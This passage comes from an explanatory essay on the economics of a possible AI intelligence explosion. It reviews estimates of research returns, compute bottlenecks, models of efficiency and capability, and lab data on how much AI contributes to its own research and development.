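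Eth and Davidson report estimates of r by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as its measure of effort. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 1.1 for linear programming. The highest was 3.5, for programs that solve satisfiability (SAT) problems, which are probably intractable in the worst case.

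Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones, including those in Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

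| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's work complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI laboratories, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are.

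Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07, and an estimate 7% lower would put r below 1. He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold, which works out to 1.33 doublings of efficiency for 1.24 doublings of staff. The two growth rates come from different periods, since his main efficiency data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and his staff data start in late 2022.

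Counting only staff may also make r too high, because laboratories have been buying more computers at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If staff and computing contributed equally to research, effort would have grown about 2.8-fold a year, and Tadepalli's r would fall to 0.90.

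Another difficulty is that many software improvements help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency in the main stage of training rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software therefore depended on larger computers, and that part might stop if the number of chips stayed fixed.

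Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until compute also increases. Nobody has shown that AI is this extreme, but estimates of r from a period of growing compute cannot rule it out.

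### Scarce computers for experiments

AI research needs researchers to think of experiments and computers to run them. If the number of chips is fixed, a growing population of AI researchers has to share the same experimental compute. Whether this stops an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ.

Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, and that AI increases the amount of thinking 100-fold. If σ is 2, the two replace each other fairly easily, and total research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, total effort less than doubles, however much thinking AI adds.

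Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If laboratories can easily replace researchers with computers, they should have shifted strongly towards computers as the price fell. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year.

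The estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute can substitute for researchers, depended on how compute was counted. Counting raw computing power gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute a good substitute. The second estimate instead counted how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. This estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more thinking is useless without more experiments.

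Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion plausible in the first case. In the second, fixed experimental compute limits research effort, so growth could accelerate only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a constant human workforce would have produced an explosion. They find this implausible.

Both estimates are weak. Nobody publishes how much compute these laboratories used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. The exact fraction does not matter if it stayed constant, but any change over time would distort the results. The problem is worse for the second model, because the assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

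Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. An improvement that halves the compute needed to train a model lets a laboratory test twice as many models of that quality on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that this does not help if useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest model, because a laboratory will use the same improvement to train a better large model. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can predict what will work at full scale. If they can, a good AI researcher might avoid most of the bottleneck by choosing experiments well.

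*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technology in general with a formula between these two cases, where σ equals 1. It sets the contribution of thinking at 0.7 because pay makes up about 70% of US spending on research and development. A tenfold increase in thinking then raises research effort only about fivefold. If the same formula and share applied to AI, r would have to be above 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for progress to accelerate.

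The share could be much lower in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If thinking's contribution to research was also a third, r would have to be above 3, higher than every central estimate in the table.

### Acceleration before full automation

Tadepalli objects to a single measure of research effort because it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates AI's efficiency at tasks it can already do from its capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do.

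In his model, an explosion with fixed hardware requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do slow the rest, as discussed earlier. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to do them all, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Efficiency improves fast enough if r is above 1, and his estimate of 1.07 is barely above that.

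He measures capability by METR's 50% time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If half the work were human-only, one doubling would reduce that share to 20% and the next to 8%.

These figures give a capability return of 3.45, above the required 1, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. But METR's tasks are much shorter than most research projects. If long projects make up more of the work than he assumes, each doubling automates less of it. If each doubling automates only about 30%, the low end of his range, the capability return falls to about 1.4, assuming his other central values are right.

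Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. An explosion followed in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges cover only the published evidence. He has more trust in the finding that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. His model leaves out experimental compute, which might be a serious bottleneck.

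In this model, an explosion is possible even though some work can always be done only by humans, so it does not require full automation. However, the model's condition for an explosion describes the long run, when humans do a very small share of the work. It does not give the level of capability at which growth would start to accelerate. So AI might not have to replace every researcher before an explosion begins, but it might have to come close.

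Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers:

- how much algorithms improve in response to more research effort, which they put at about 1, because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year;
- how much capability improves in response to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5, so that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index;
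- how much research effort increases when AI gains one point, which nobody has measured directly.

The product has to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

One test of whether AI meets this condition compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, technical staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold of 15%. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

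Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is too high, and research also depends on experiments, so research effort has probably increased by less than that, which strengthens their conclusion. However, 9% is an average, and they expect later points to have had larger effects. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be 19% a point, above the threshold.

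The conclusion is also sensitive to r. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% a point, and the feedback would already be slightly too strong to fade out. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), however, Naam reads the evidence as showing that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach the threshold.

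Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing number from spending. By this method, one point would be worth 15% only if laboratories spent at least half their research budgets on running AI researchers. The laboratories don't publish this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%.

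Even an acceleration that passes the threshold may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of its own development much more than others, and some of those parts have limited room to improve. For example, if a laboratory's code uses its chips at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double the code's speed. Growth could accelerate for a while and then slow when the parts that AI does not improve become the constraint.

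### Figures from AI laboratories

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. It sorted its R&D work into 378 categories, weighted each category by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

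This is a large change in six months, but it should have only a modest effect on the pace of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nobody did the rest any faster, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's report of no sustained twofold acceleration. The ratings come from Anthropic's own models, and the company has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks the ratings cover.

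Anthropic's figures for code show a larger change. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the company's report, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code. Citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Cunningham and colleagues report that the company's engineers now merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI often writes longer programs than people do and engineers may merge code that would not have been worth writing by hand.

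The same Anthropic report also compares Claude models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is closer to measuring the ability that the takeoff point depends on, although the selection of decisions could affect the result.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention. According to a chart reproduced in Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from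 almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI evidently finds the agents valuable, but this spending doesn't measure how much faster its research has become.

Productivity surveys are not much more reliable, because people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In a METR experiment the year before, experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

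Outside researchers have also tested whether agents can carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A test of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that the agents' main weakness was the scientific work, since they completed the engineering.

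Developers' own tests show an uneven pattern too. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Agents that improve algorithms on their own tend to make quick gains and then get stuck. With the time and computers people have given them, these agents are probably still below the takeoff point.

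### Test scores and full replacement

AI now outperforms most people on many tests of reasoning, programming and mathematics. Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that superhuman AI is already here and that the world remains much the same. Slow change in the world is weak evidence about AI research, because laboratories could improve their models much faster than companies adopt them. Measurements of the research itself are more relevant, and they have not shown an acceleration that could continue without more people and computers.

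Progress has sped up on some measures. The time horizon of leading models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days since 2023. But laboratories were also hiring quickly and buying many more chips, which could explain much of the change. An intelligence explosion would require progress to keep accelerating after laboratories stopped adding staff and chips.

This counts against takeoff starting at human-level test scores. If reaching those scores were enough, systems that have reached them should be able to keep improving AI without people, and they apparently cannot. The evidence is weaker against an acceleration that has only just begun. If AI had taken over all research with r at 1.07 and software efficiency doubling every six months, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the last. The doubling time would take more than five years to halve, and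 nobody would notice this for a long time in data this noisy.

An explosion may require AI to replace the whole research workforce, which no laboratory has done. If so, AI should speed up research only moderately while it leads a quarter of the work. But we would expect the same moderate speedup at this stage if r is below 1 or if experiments are the bottleneck, so today's measurements cannot show which of these views is right.

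To get better data, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen research teams more computing power, more labour or both, and compare their progress. AI could supply the extra labour, which would make the experiment cheaper. If teams with many more AI researchers but the same computing power made much faster progress, computing power would be less of a bottleneck than its scarcity suggests. If they made little progress, replacing the remaining human researchers would probably not start an explosion without more computing power.
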